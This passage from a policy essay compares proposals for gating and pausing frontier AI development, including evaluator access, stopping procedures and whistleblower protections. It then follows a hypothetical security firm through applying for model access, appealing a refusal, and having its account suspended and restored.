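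Rosenbacke and colleagues criticised Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, because the evaluators could inspect and warn but not stop anything. In his November outline, Amodei partly addresses this criticism by letting the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act addresses the same danger by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. A fixed wait is easier to check than a growth limit, which needs an agreed measure of capability, but the wait may be too long for a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one.

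ARI comes closest to asking for a rule-bound gate. It calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for stopping a model, and penalties that do not depend on political whims. However, its six conditions do not mention deadlines, written reasons or appeals, and a procedure can be clearly defined without them.

Officials and reviewers also depend on people inside companies to tell them when a test result goes missing. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act lets members of the public report incidents confidentially but leaves out the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. An employee who fears dismissal is less likely to report an incident this way.

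### The security firm applies again

Suppose the twelve-person company that tests hospital networks applies to a gate with all these parts. The AI developer runs the gate, and the law sets the procedure and provides an independent reviewer. Applicants still need two years of trading, but the criteria now allow "equivalent experience" instead. Because that phrase is a standard, the developer has published ten sample cases, as Davis would have advised.

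The company applies on a Monday. On the fourth working day, an official tells it that one hospital's consent is unsigned and that nothing else is missing. The company sends a signed copy two days later, and the developer's 20 working days begin.

Fifteen working days later, the company gets a refusal letter signed by a named manager, with no secret annex. The company has traded for eighteen months, and according to the letter, its founders' ten years of similar work do not count because they did it for another employer. The company can reapply in six months, or sooner with evidence that the founders were personally in charge of tests.

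The company appeals three days later, citing the seventh sample case, in which the developer admitted a one-year-old firm whose founders had led authorised tests elsewhere for five years. The reviewer calls two of the founders' former clients, who confirm that the founders ran their tests. The sample case does not require the founders to have owned the earlier firm, so the reviewer reverses the refusal eight working days after the appeal. About six and a half weeks after first applying, the company gets six months' access to the model on the developer's computers, but the reviewer has no power to give it the weights.

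The developer adds the case to its published examples, without naming the company, so the next similar firm should not need to appeal. Even if the company had not appealed, its file would have had a 6 per cent chance of being audited, because auditors drew 30 of that year's 500 refusals.

Three months later, someone starts using the company's account to probe a hospital that is not one of the company's clients. The official on duty suspends the account at 3 a.m. and records why. An official from another office reviews the suspension that afternoon and finds that the login was stolen. The company replaces its security keys, and the second official restores its access the next morning.
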